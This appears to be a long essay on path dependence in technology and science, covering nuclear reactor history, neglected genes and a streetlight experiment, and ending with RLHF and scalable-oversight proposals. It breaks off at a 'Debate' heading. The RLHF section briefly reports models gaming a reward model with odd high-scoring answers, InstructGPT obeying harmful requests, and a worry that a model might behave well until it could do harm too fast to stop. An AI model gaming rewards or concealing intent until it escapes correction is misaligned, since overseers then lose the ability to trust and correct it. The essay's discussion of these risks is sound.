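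Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable losses are rare in markets, because somebody can usually make money by preventing them. A company that owned technology B in Arthur's table could spend 90 on discounts for early customers, since B is worth 300 more than A to the first 100 adopters. If payoffs depended on the final number of users, and adopters knew the table and expected enough others to join them, they could choose B without a discount. Arthur's model excludes both possibilities by assuming that nobody owns the technologies and that payoffs depend only on past adopters.

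Those assumptions are restrictive for consumer products, but the first fits published research quite well. When researchers publish an alignment method for anyone to use, a company that pays to develop it further has a limited chance of recovering the money. A charitable funder or a large laboratory could still pay, as the head of a laboratory could in Kitcher's example. Liebowitz and Margolis are themselves less confident that people avoid lock-in outside markets, such as in law, where nobody can get rich by selling a better rule.

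### Lock-in through hardware and scientific institutions

Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery" is an example of increasing returns within AI. Training a neural network involves a huge number of simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time. Researchers had the main algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to running them at scale. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games, eventually made this practical. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

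Once neural networks became popular, chip makers designed hardware for them. This made neural networks cheaper to train and made methods that need other kinds of calculation relatively more expensive. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers. A research team that compares them with a standard design may reject them because of the chips it has.

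This is good evidence that existing equipment affects which ideas people adopt, but weaker evidence that researchers made an avoidable error. Researchers in the 1980s had no easy way to find out how neural networks would perform on chips that didn't exist, and nobody knows how well capsule networks would perform on suitable hardware. Neural networks did eventually get suitable hardware, but that is not very reassuring, because it depended on chips that people had bought to play games.

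*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes a much broader claim about science as a whole. It compares science to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly making the small adjustment that reduces error fastest. Gradient descent can get stuck on a solution that no small adjustment improves, even when a better one exists further away. Mabrok thinks science gets stuck in the same way by following whatever is most tractable, easiest to test and best rewarded, and concludes that our present knowledge is almost certainly not the best we could have had for the same effort.

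The analogy is helpful, but the argument claims too much. Mabrok argues that small changes to existing frameworks no longer bring significant improvements, while a fundamentally different framework would do better. But the paper also calls step-by-step science enormously productive, and a field that is still improving in small steps hasn't reached the bottom of its valley, where such steps stop helping. Mabrok also has no way to score frameworks that nobody has developed, so the claim that one of them would do better remains a guess.

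Some of the examples are weak too. Mabrok suggests that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow may be hard to solve because they treat a fluid as continuous when it consists of molecules. As evidence, Mabrok cites lattice Boltzmann methods, which simulate a fluid as particles interacting on a grid and often capture complicated flows more naturally. But researchers already use these methods alongside the equations, so the example doesn't show that the field is locked in.

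Mabrok's example from aerodynamics looks more like the case of the video recorders than like lock-in. In 1894, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a theory of how wings produce lift, and Cambridge mathematicians dismissed it, partly because he was an outsider. German researchers developed a similar theory that gave engineers workable predictions, and the British eventually accepted it. Mabrok attributes this largely to wartime momentum, but the German theory's practical success is at least as good an explanation.

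The paper is more convincing about scientific institutions. Graduate students spend years mastering established methods, and later rely on that training when they review other people's papers. Grant agencies ask for preliminary results, which are much easier to produce with a method that already works. These practices give a popular method an advantage that grows with the number of people using it, as in Arthur's model. A grant panel that compares a mature method with an undeveloped one on preliminary results is in effect comparing the model's 15 with its 4. To choose well, the panel would need to estimate how good each method could become with similar investment, which is hard to judge from preliminary results.

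## Light-water nuclear reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use reactors filled with ordinary water, which engineers call light water. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that they do so largely because the US Navy chose light water for its submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had a long lead. Cowan used the case to illustrate Arthur's idea that increasing returns can let an inferior technology win.

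### The designs open after 1945

A reactor gets its heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and most designs slow the neutrons down with a material called a moderator because slow neutrons do this better. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The designs that matter most here differ in what they use for these two jobs:

- Light-water reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split kind than natural uranium does.
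- Heavy-water reactors use water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs very few neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. Only about one part in 5,000 of natural water is heavy water, which makes it expensive to produce.
- Gas-graphite reactors slow the neutrons with graphite and carry the heat away with a gas such as carbon dioxide. The early ones also ran on natural uranium, but they had to be large, because neutrons travel about five times as far in graphite as in water.

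In the late 1940s nobody knew whether any reactor could compete with a conventional power station. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) describes the wide range of designs that were tried. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear technology, funded four reactors, including a submarine prototype and an experimental "breeder", which was meant to make more fuel than it used. The AEC later tried reactors cooled by liquid sodium, helium and organic liquids, and some with the fuel dissolved in water.

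Cost estimates did little to narrow the choice of reactor. A 1954 summary that Cowan cites estimated the cost of electricity at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for two kinds of light-water reactor, 6.5 for a breeder and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. It said that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

### From submarines to power stations

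Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed an engine that would fit inside a submarine. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested a reactor that used water under high pressure. It could be very compact, and the Navy already knew how to build and maintain water systems.

Rickover also developed a sodium-cooled reactor, which he preferred at first because it was efficient and had silent pumps. The water reactor worked well, and the submarine USS Nautilus went to sea with one in January 1955. The sodium reactor on USS Seawolf leaked because the sodium was incompatible with the steel around it, and the Navy eventually replaced it with a water reactor. The Navy had good reasons to prefer water, but those reasons concerned submarines, and compactness matters much less in a power station on land.

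The naval light-water design was adopted for civilian power because it was ready. In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised to develop peaceful uses of nuclear power, and Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, describes adapting a naval reactor as the fastest way to do it. Eisenhower had just cut funding for a troubled aircraft-carrier reactor, and Rickover's team turned that project into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. According to Cowan, the AEC wanted to do more research first but lost the argument.

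Shippingport was running in less than four years, but Touran puts its capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. Its main benefit was experience. The Navy's engineers had already developed sealed pumps, valves and welding methods for water reactors, and the Shippingport programme showed that uranium oxide was a surprisingly good fuel. The next large plant of this type, at Rowe in Massachusetts, cost 23% less than projected. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, the two main manufacturers, had finished or started eight power reactors in America and Europe.

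### Subsidies and fixed prices

Much of the US government's support for nuclear power was open to any reactor design. From 1955 the AEC offered research and other help to companies willing to build demonstration plants, and it accepted proposals for several types of reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress that they wouldn't sell commercial reactors without such protection. In Europe, however, American subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Cowan notes that this helped the two companies considerably.

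The orders began when the manufacturers took on the financial risk. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey under a "turnkey" contract, which fixes the price and makes the supplier pay for any overrun. General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) counts 14 turnkey plants, on which both companies lost a great deal of money.

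Liebowitz and Margolis expect early discounts to keep a better technology from losing out, but with light-water reactors the discounts came from the companies whose design was already ahead. The discounts worked so well that utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price in the year and a half after the offers ended in mid-1966.

### Orders that ran ahead of the evidence

Those utilities knew very little about what they were buying. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants started up in 1968 and 1969, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, equivalent to about 70 large reactors. That was roughly a third of what they ordered by 1975, though they later cancelled many orders. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today before anyone had real cost and operating data from the earliest commercial ones.

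Smaller plants were a poor guide to the larger ones being ordered. Cowan cites a study by Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian which found that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts. The average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 megawatts.

In 1967, a utility could see that dozens of others had ordered light-water reactors, but it could not tell what one would cost to build and run. Cowan thinks that orders also encouraged more orders across the Atlantic, because European interest in light water reassured American utilities and the rush of American orders reassured the Europeans. Neither side gave the other much new evidence about how the reactors performed.

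Plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, which does not fit Arthur's model well. Experience did lower costs somewhat, and Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. But larger designs, new safety rules and long delays seem to have added more to costs than experience saved. About half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they had learned to a second. Light water's lead probably owed more to confidence, trained engineers and established suppliers than to falling costs.

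Because feedback came late, utilities also misjudged whether to buy a reactor more than which kind to buy. After 1975, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors and cancelled the few they did order, rather than switching to heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors.

### Whether light water was the worse design

Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior". The evidence for this varies by measure and is strongest for reliability. In international records up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better than light-water ones, though Cowan acknowledges that these figures don't account for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better when the figures are averaged by country, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still trails heavy water.

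Cowan's two cost estimates relied partly on figures from Ontario Hydro, the Canadian utility that ran many heavy-water reactors. The lower of the two assumes that other operators would keep their plants running as much of the time as Ontario Hydro did, so part of the cost advantage may have come from good management.

The safety argument is that a light-water reactor depends on a steady supply of water. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the fuel stays hot enough to melt. Rofer points out that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both involved a loss of coolant. Sodium-cooled breeders had partial meltdowns too, in Idaho in 1955 and near Detroit in 1966.

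The main counter-evidence, from Gillespie and colleagues, is that light water did better than its rivals in the AEC's own demonstrations. The organic-cooled plant at Piqua, Ohio, took two years after completion to start a chain reaction. The sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had so many equipment failures that the AEC gave up on the design in 1964. Two heavy-water projects had delays and other problems.

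These results show that light water was the design most ready for use in 1963, which gave utilities a good reason to buy it. They are weaker evidence about which design could have become best, because light water had already had a decade of naval development. Some of the failures also came from haste. The AEC signed the contract for the Detroit breeder although its safety advisers wanted more research first. The demonstrations were also a poor test of the strongest rivals, which Canada and Britain were developing with more success.

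Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive, and nobody can observe which one that is. Heavy water was plausibly better than light water, but the estimates from the 1950s couldn't have shown it, so the adoption of light water looks more like bad luck than the avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence.

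Rofer, who worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos when the AEC closed it, puts more blame on a later decision. From about 1968 Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who directed the AEC's reactor research, put all of its resources into a sodium-cooled breeder and ended work on other designs. Light water was already ahead by then, so this decision can't explain why it won, but it may help explain why no American rival was ready when costs rose. Shaw chose breeders even though they were harder to build, because people expected uranium to run out and breeders seemed essential. Then prospectors found more uranium, the programme fell behind, and its prototype at Clinch River, Tennessee, failed. A field can therefore also lose its alternatives by putting all its resources into the design that looks most promising.

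### Countries that began with another design

Britain opened its first commercial-scale nuclear plant, the gas-graphite station at Calder Hall, in 1956. It then developed an advanced gas-cooled reactor and did not open a light-water power station until 1995. Cowan notes that the British design had a poor reputation for years but looked more reliable than the other designs by the mid-1980s.

France also started with gas-graphite reactors and hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, would spread them across the continent. Around 1970, France gave them up, chose a standard light-water design and built it in bulk. Sweden opened a small heavy-water reactor in 1964, closed it ten years later and did very well with light water. Canada stayed with heavy water and developed a successful commercial reactor, the Candu.

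The French case shows that early experience with a reactor design doesn't necessarily commit a country to it, although France switched to the design that was already the leading choice elsewhere. Canada's experience suggests that an alternative can survive if one large customer keeps buying it.

### Returning to other designs in 2026

Every nuclear power plant operating in the United States in 2016 used light water. On 9 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical works in Seadrift, Texas. It was the country's first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (*NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). Each reactor will have a "pebble bed", a core of fuel balls. The Atomic Energy Commission had cancelled a pebble-bed power reactor in the 1940s, and some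 of the project's engineers went on to work on the submarine reactor.

World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow has not yet decided to build the plant, which would need an operating licence in addition to its construction permit and would start up early in the next decade at best.

The public cost is already high. According to an American Nuclear Society article reprinted in nuclear-news' *USA government handing out $billions to X-energy and TerraPower* (2026), the chief executive of X-energy, which designed the reactor, expects about $2.15 billion in federal money for the project. The four reactors would produce 320 megawatts, at roughly $6,700 of public money per kilowatt. X-energy also has to create much of its own supply chain. It is building a fuel factory in Tennessee and has signed contracts for more highly enriched uranium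 and for extra capacity to make nuclear-grade graphite. Canary Media's *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* reports that the company hopes to spread such costs over as many as 144 reactors.

Another company, TerraPower, is further along and is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left in September 2026, but *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that TerraPower still expects to open the plant in 2031.

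American companies can return to other designs, but after some 60 years they still need large subsidies to do it. Their return doesn't prove that utilities chose badly in the 1960s, because these reactors may be better for a chemical works without being better for an ordinary power station. Dow wants high-temperature steam as well as electricity, and X-energy's coated fuel should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional plant.

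### Reactors and research methods

Research methods should be much easier to abandon than reactors. Dow expects its plant to run for 60 years, and an owner who regrets a reactor after five years still has the reactor and the debt. An alignment team can often change its method within months and keep the same staff and computers. The reactor case is therefore a poor guide to how long a research field would take to switch methods.

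The history of light-water reactors suggests how an alignment method could spread. The U.S. Navy chose the design to power submarines, and utilities later adopted it to generate electricity because it was ready and had experienced people behind it. For the same reason, a training method that makes today's chatbots more helpful could become the standard way to control far more capable systems. Utilities did learn what their reactors cost, but only after placing most of their orders. Alignment researchers may not get comparable evidence about a method until developers already rely on it.

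## Why biologists keep studying the same genes

The history of nuclear power is a single case, but genetics offers thousands of similar choices to compare. Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists choose which to study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that 5% of these genes account for half of the publications and that 27% had never been studied in a full publication.

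### What predicts how much attention a gene gets

Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 chemical, physical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of protein that cells make from it. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the number of publications on each of the other 10%, and repeated this with different random splits. They measured its accuracy with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

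| Information the model used | Correlation with actual publications |
|---|---|
| 15 most useful features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| All features, plus the year of the first publication on the gene | 0.75 |
| All features, plus the number of publications on matching genes in other species | 0.87 |

Scientists had already suspected that each of the 15 features affects how easy a gene is to study. For example, a protein is easier to detect if many tissues make a lot of it. Another feature is how much of the gene's protein is in HeLa cells, a line of human cells that laboratories have grown since the 1950s.

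Biologists also tend to keep studying genes that were discovered early. The 16% of human genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature published in 2015. Human genes with counterparts in mice, flies or yeast also get more study, because researchers can do experiments on these species that would be expensive or unethical in people.

This is good evidence that ease influences what biologists study, but it doesn't separate ease from importance. Several of the 15 features measure how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene. A mutation with a severe effect is easy to notice, but it also suggests that the body needs the gene. The 0.87 figure has a similar problem, because an important gene may attract research in both humans and mice.

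Stoeger and colleagues compared the attention genes received with signs of their medical importance. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show such signs, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Nobody knows how much more attention a gene deserves for being three times as likely to matter, so these figures can't show whether the attention was disproportionate. The funding figures are more informative. A similar model predicted how much money each gene received from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that describe known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73.

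### Where neglected genes drop out

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, tested whether genes are neglected because experiments seldom point to them. They used experiments that measure nearly all genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, researchers had found significant changes in 18,295 genes but named only 161 of them in titles and abstracts.

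An abstract has room for only a few genes, so the small number named is unsurprising. But the 161 genes named were much better studied than the 18,295 found in the experiments, which had received about as much attention as human genes in general. Later papers that cited these experiments also favoured well-studied genes. So the experiments do find neglected genes, but scientists drop them somewhere between getting the results and writing them up.

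Ready-made materials seem to affect this choice. Genes in the activity studies were about four times as likely to be named if scientists knew of a compound that affects them. Another strong predictor was whether the Addgene catalogue offered a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries the gene into cells for experiments. Richardson and colleagues suspect that part of this link exists because laboratories make plasmids for genes they already study. If so, each study may leave materials that make the next one easier, a form of Arthur's increasing returns.

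Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to get more citations, although Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference for large-scale experiments. A lack of citations therefore doesn't seem to be why scientists avoid these genes. But these comparisons include only published papers, and a young researcher may still worry about spending three years on a gene and having nothing to publish.

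Biologists favored familiar genes even when studying a new disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists had ignored genes that large-scale experiments linked to the disease, unless those genes were already well studied. The analysis came early in the pandemic, before anyone could judge how important each gene was.

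### Whether neglected genes would have repaid the effort

Some neglected genes have turned out to be valuable. C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed it up for years. Researchers eventually found that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Richardson and colleagues used an early version of their search tool to pick out *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in connection with ageing. *Sfpq* led them to discover that long genes become less active with age in most tissues, and two other groups published similar findings within months.

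A few successes don't show that the average neglected gene is a good one to study. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, published in 2026, reports that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, active in fewer tissues and under weaker evolutionary constraint. Weaker constraint means more changes to the gene have survived natural selection, which suggests the body can often function without it. Biologists may therefore have been right to neglect some of these genes, especially when studying them was expensive.

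Expense is now a weaker reason to avoid unstudied genes. Stoeger and colleagues found that data that could help plan experiments already existed for 83% of them. Even so, they estimated that studying every gene sufficiently would take at least five decades at the current rate. Grants that required no preliminary results funded work on much the same genes as other grants, so the need for preliminary results can't be the whole explanation.

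The economist Matteo Tranchero found more direct evidence of value by studying genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease. The new gene-disease links they found often involved neglected genes and were on average more scientifically valuable than comparable links from studies of genes chosen in advance. This advantage was larger for genes that are hard to study, although studies of chosen genes did better for well-known genes. However, in separate work on drug companies, Tranchero found that about a third of the investment that genome-wide studies stimulated went to false leads.

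None of this shows what would have happened if biologists had divided their effort differently. A convincing test would randomly assign similar research teams to either neglected or well-studied genes, then compare their results years later.

### An experiment on the streetlight effect

"Big Data's Streetlight Effect", an article in *The New Republic*, retells an old joke about a drunk who looks for his wallet under a streetlight, instead of where he dropped it, because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a game.

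Five players faced five mountains, each hiding a gem. They knew that each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players took turns to choose a mountain, and then everyone saw which gems they had found. Each player received the full value of their gem, even if several had chosen the same mountain. They then chose again, with the gems in the same places. Before some rounds, the players saw what one mountain held.

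Suppose they saw a ruby. A player who takes it twice gets 12. A player who explores an unknown mountain alone can expect 4 from the first choice and 7 from the second, because the player can return to the ruby if there was no diamond. That makes 11, so taking the ruby is better.

But if all five players explore the four unknown mountains, they have a 59% chance of finding a diamond that they can all take next time. Each player can then expect about 12.95. However, a player who takes the ruby first can still use whatever the others find, so everyone would rather leave the exploring to somebody else.

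Hoelzemann and colleagues ran 480 rounds of this game online with 120 participants:

| Gem revealed at the start | Payoff as a share of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

Showing players a ruby lowered their total payoffs by about 5% compared with showing them nothing. On average, each player earned about 1 more from the first choice but 1.6 less from the second. Players still explored more than the theory predicted for purely self-interested players, who would all have taken the ruby.

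Competition reduced the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby no longer significantly lowered payoffs, though it still seemed to make finding a diamond less likely. When only the first player could earn anything, revealing a ruby didn't change how much the group explored. The players had to spread out, much as Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists do.

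Because the researchers controlled what players saw, the experiment is strong evidence that a good known option can discourage exploration. However, every mountain was equally easy to explore, so the experiment doesn't test whether convenient tools attract researchers. The effect also depends on how rare diamonds are. If they were extremely rare, taking the ruby would be best for the whole group. Scientists seldom know their odds of finding something better than what they already have.

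### Early discoveries and later breakthroughs

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research on inherited disease. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol. Researchers concentrated on APOA1 and didn't identify the gene whose mutations cause the disease, ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, had received a similar number of publications, but early work on it found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and identified the responsible gene in 1991.

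To see whether this was typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to thousands of diseases. For some diseases, the best gene found by 2000 was of medium value. These diseases were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a high-value gene by 2019 than diseases with only low-value genes in 2000, and finding one took 1.7 years longer on average. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 16 points, which doesn't match these main results.

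The researchers found longer delays even among diseases for which scientists eventually found a high-value gene, so the delay probably can't be fully explained by the possibility that some diseases may have no such gene. The database's score is a harder problem, because it partly counts publications and adds extra points for work in mice and rats. It therefore measures how thoroughly scientists have studied a gene as well as how valuable the gene is, and a gene that nobody follows up is unlikely to get a high score.

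Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for a causal effect, using the fact that only some genes have a mouse counterpart. Those genes are cheaper to study, and on average they appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be of medium value, which makes an early medium-value discovery more likely. Using this variation, the researchers estimated that such a discovery makes a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delays it by 16 years.

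These estimates are probably too large. The comparison group includes diseases that already had a high-value gene by 2000, which exaggerates the difference. Diseases with many medium-value genes may also have fewer high-value ones to find. The simpler comparison is more believable and suggests a modest delay that the field usually recovers from.

### When easier access widens research

Making research easier can also lead scientists to explore more. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied what happened when genetically engineered mice became easier to obtain. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making them. One produces Onco mice by adding genes that make them prone to cancer and other diseases. The other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a particular tissue.

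DuPont's licence required annual reports on experiments, restricted informal sharing of mice, and gave the company a share of revenue from any commercial product. Researchers who created a new mouse instead needed at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999, the NIH negotiated agreements that removed most of these obstacles for academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

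Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new mouse. About a tenth of the papers described Cre-lox or Onco mice, and the rest described mice that the agreements didn't affect. After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose relative to citations to the other papers, and most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that hadn't cited the mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used more keywords that were new to research on that mouse. In the 2016 version of the paper, they also report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

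The comparison with unaffected mice makes it unlikely that general growth in genetics explains the result. But some newcomers may have switched from the unaffected mice, which would make the gain look larger than it was. The new keywords show that research became more varied, but they don't measure its value.

Ease of use narrows research in some cases and widens it in others, and the kind of tool may explain the difference. A plasmid for one gene makes that gene more attractive to study than its neighbours, whereas scientists can use Cre-lox to study many different genes. Making a general method cheaper makes it easier to try something new, but still favours questions the method can answer. For example, cheaper mice are little help in studying a human gene that has no counterpart in mice.

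## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the methods meant to follow it

Developers can also use RLHF to train a model towards almost any behaviour that people can recognise. Some of the researchers who developed it saw it as a first step towards methods that would let people supervise models whose work they could no longer judge unaided. RLHF helped make chatbots a huge commercial success, while those methods are still mostly experimental.

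### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. This works well for games that keep score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly. A person could watch and reward the robot, but it might need thousands of hours of practice.

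Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second neural network to predict people's judgements. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip that looked closer to the goal, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. The second network learned from these choices and scored the rest of the program's behaviour, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

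OpenAI later used the same idea to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, which relied on about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
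2. The model produces several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors rank the answers, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings.
3. The main model answers another 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a single number. For each pair of answers, its error, or loss, is

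loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The reward model then gives the contractor's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from.

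In the third step, training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the main model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model as it was after the first step. The second term penalizes drift from that starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward model only roughly predicts what people like, so without a penalty the main model may learn to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

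For example, suppose one answer scores 3, but the model has become 100 times as likely to give it. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × ln 100, or about 2.3, which lowers the score to 0.7. Another answer scores only 1, but the model is just as likely to give it as before, so it has no penalty and ends up with the higher score.

OpenAI also found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by adding a third term, γ log π(text), which rewards the model for predicting text from its original training data. This recovered most of the lost performance, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 at translation and on two reading tests.

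### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, later explained that he had pursued it because he thought the "simplest plausible strategies" for alignment involved people evaluating a model's actions and training it to produce actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

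Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. Because the more ambitious methods he had in mind also needed expensive judgements, he wanted to show that the basic version worked.

Applying RLHF to language models took longer than he had hoped. A prototype in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 after building a lot of new infrastructure. A second project refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and other colleagues then developed InstructGPT.

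In InstructGPT's best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) to those of plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no supervised fine-tuning. The result also held when OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Some readers mistakenly think the small model beat a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, probably because the paper's first chart uses such a model as the baseline.

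When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the helpful prompt 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Contractors who had not supplied any training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few people.

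InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but it was not always safer. It usually obeyed harmful requests, and when users asked for toxic text, it wrote text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, traces ChatGPT partly to InstructGPT and partly to WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. Other companies were also using RLHF to train chatbots. Irving had moved to DeepMind and led work there on Sparrow, and Anthropic had trained its own assistant this way. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had doubted that such a simple approach would work. Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards,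 "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

By 2018 researchers had proposed three main ways to go beyond RLHF. All three address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too difficult for its supervisors to judge directly.

Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs. To check whether a 2,000-page contract contradicts itself, for example, a person could have one AI summarise each clause and others compare the summaries in pairs. A new model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person can use copies of it as helpers on a harder question.

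Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. In his proposal, people first use RLHF to train assistants for fairly simple judging tasks, such as checking whether a summary leaves out an important event. The assistants then help people judge a more capable system, which can become an assistant in turn. OpenAI's researchers tried something close to this with summaries of books, which take people a long time to check directly.

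Both proposals reuse the reward models and training software of RLHF. They also add a serious risk, because a mistake by one AI helper can affect everything built on its answer. Ngo agrees with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the helpers, which may be unsafe in combination even if each one is safe.

### Debate

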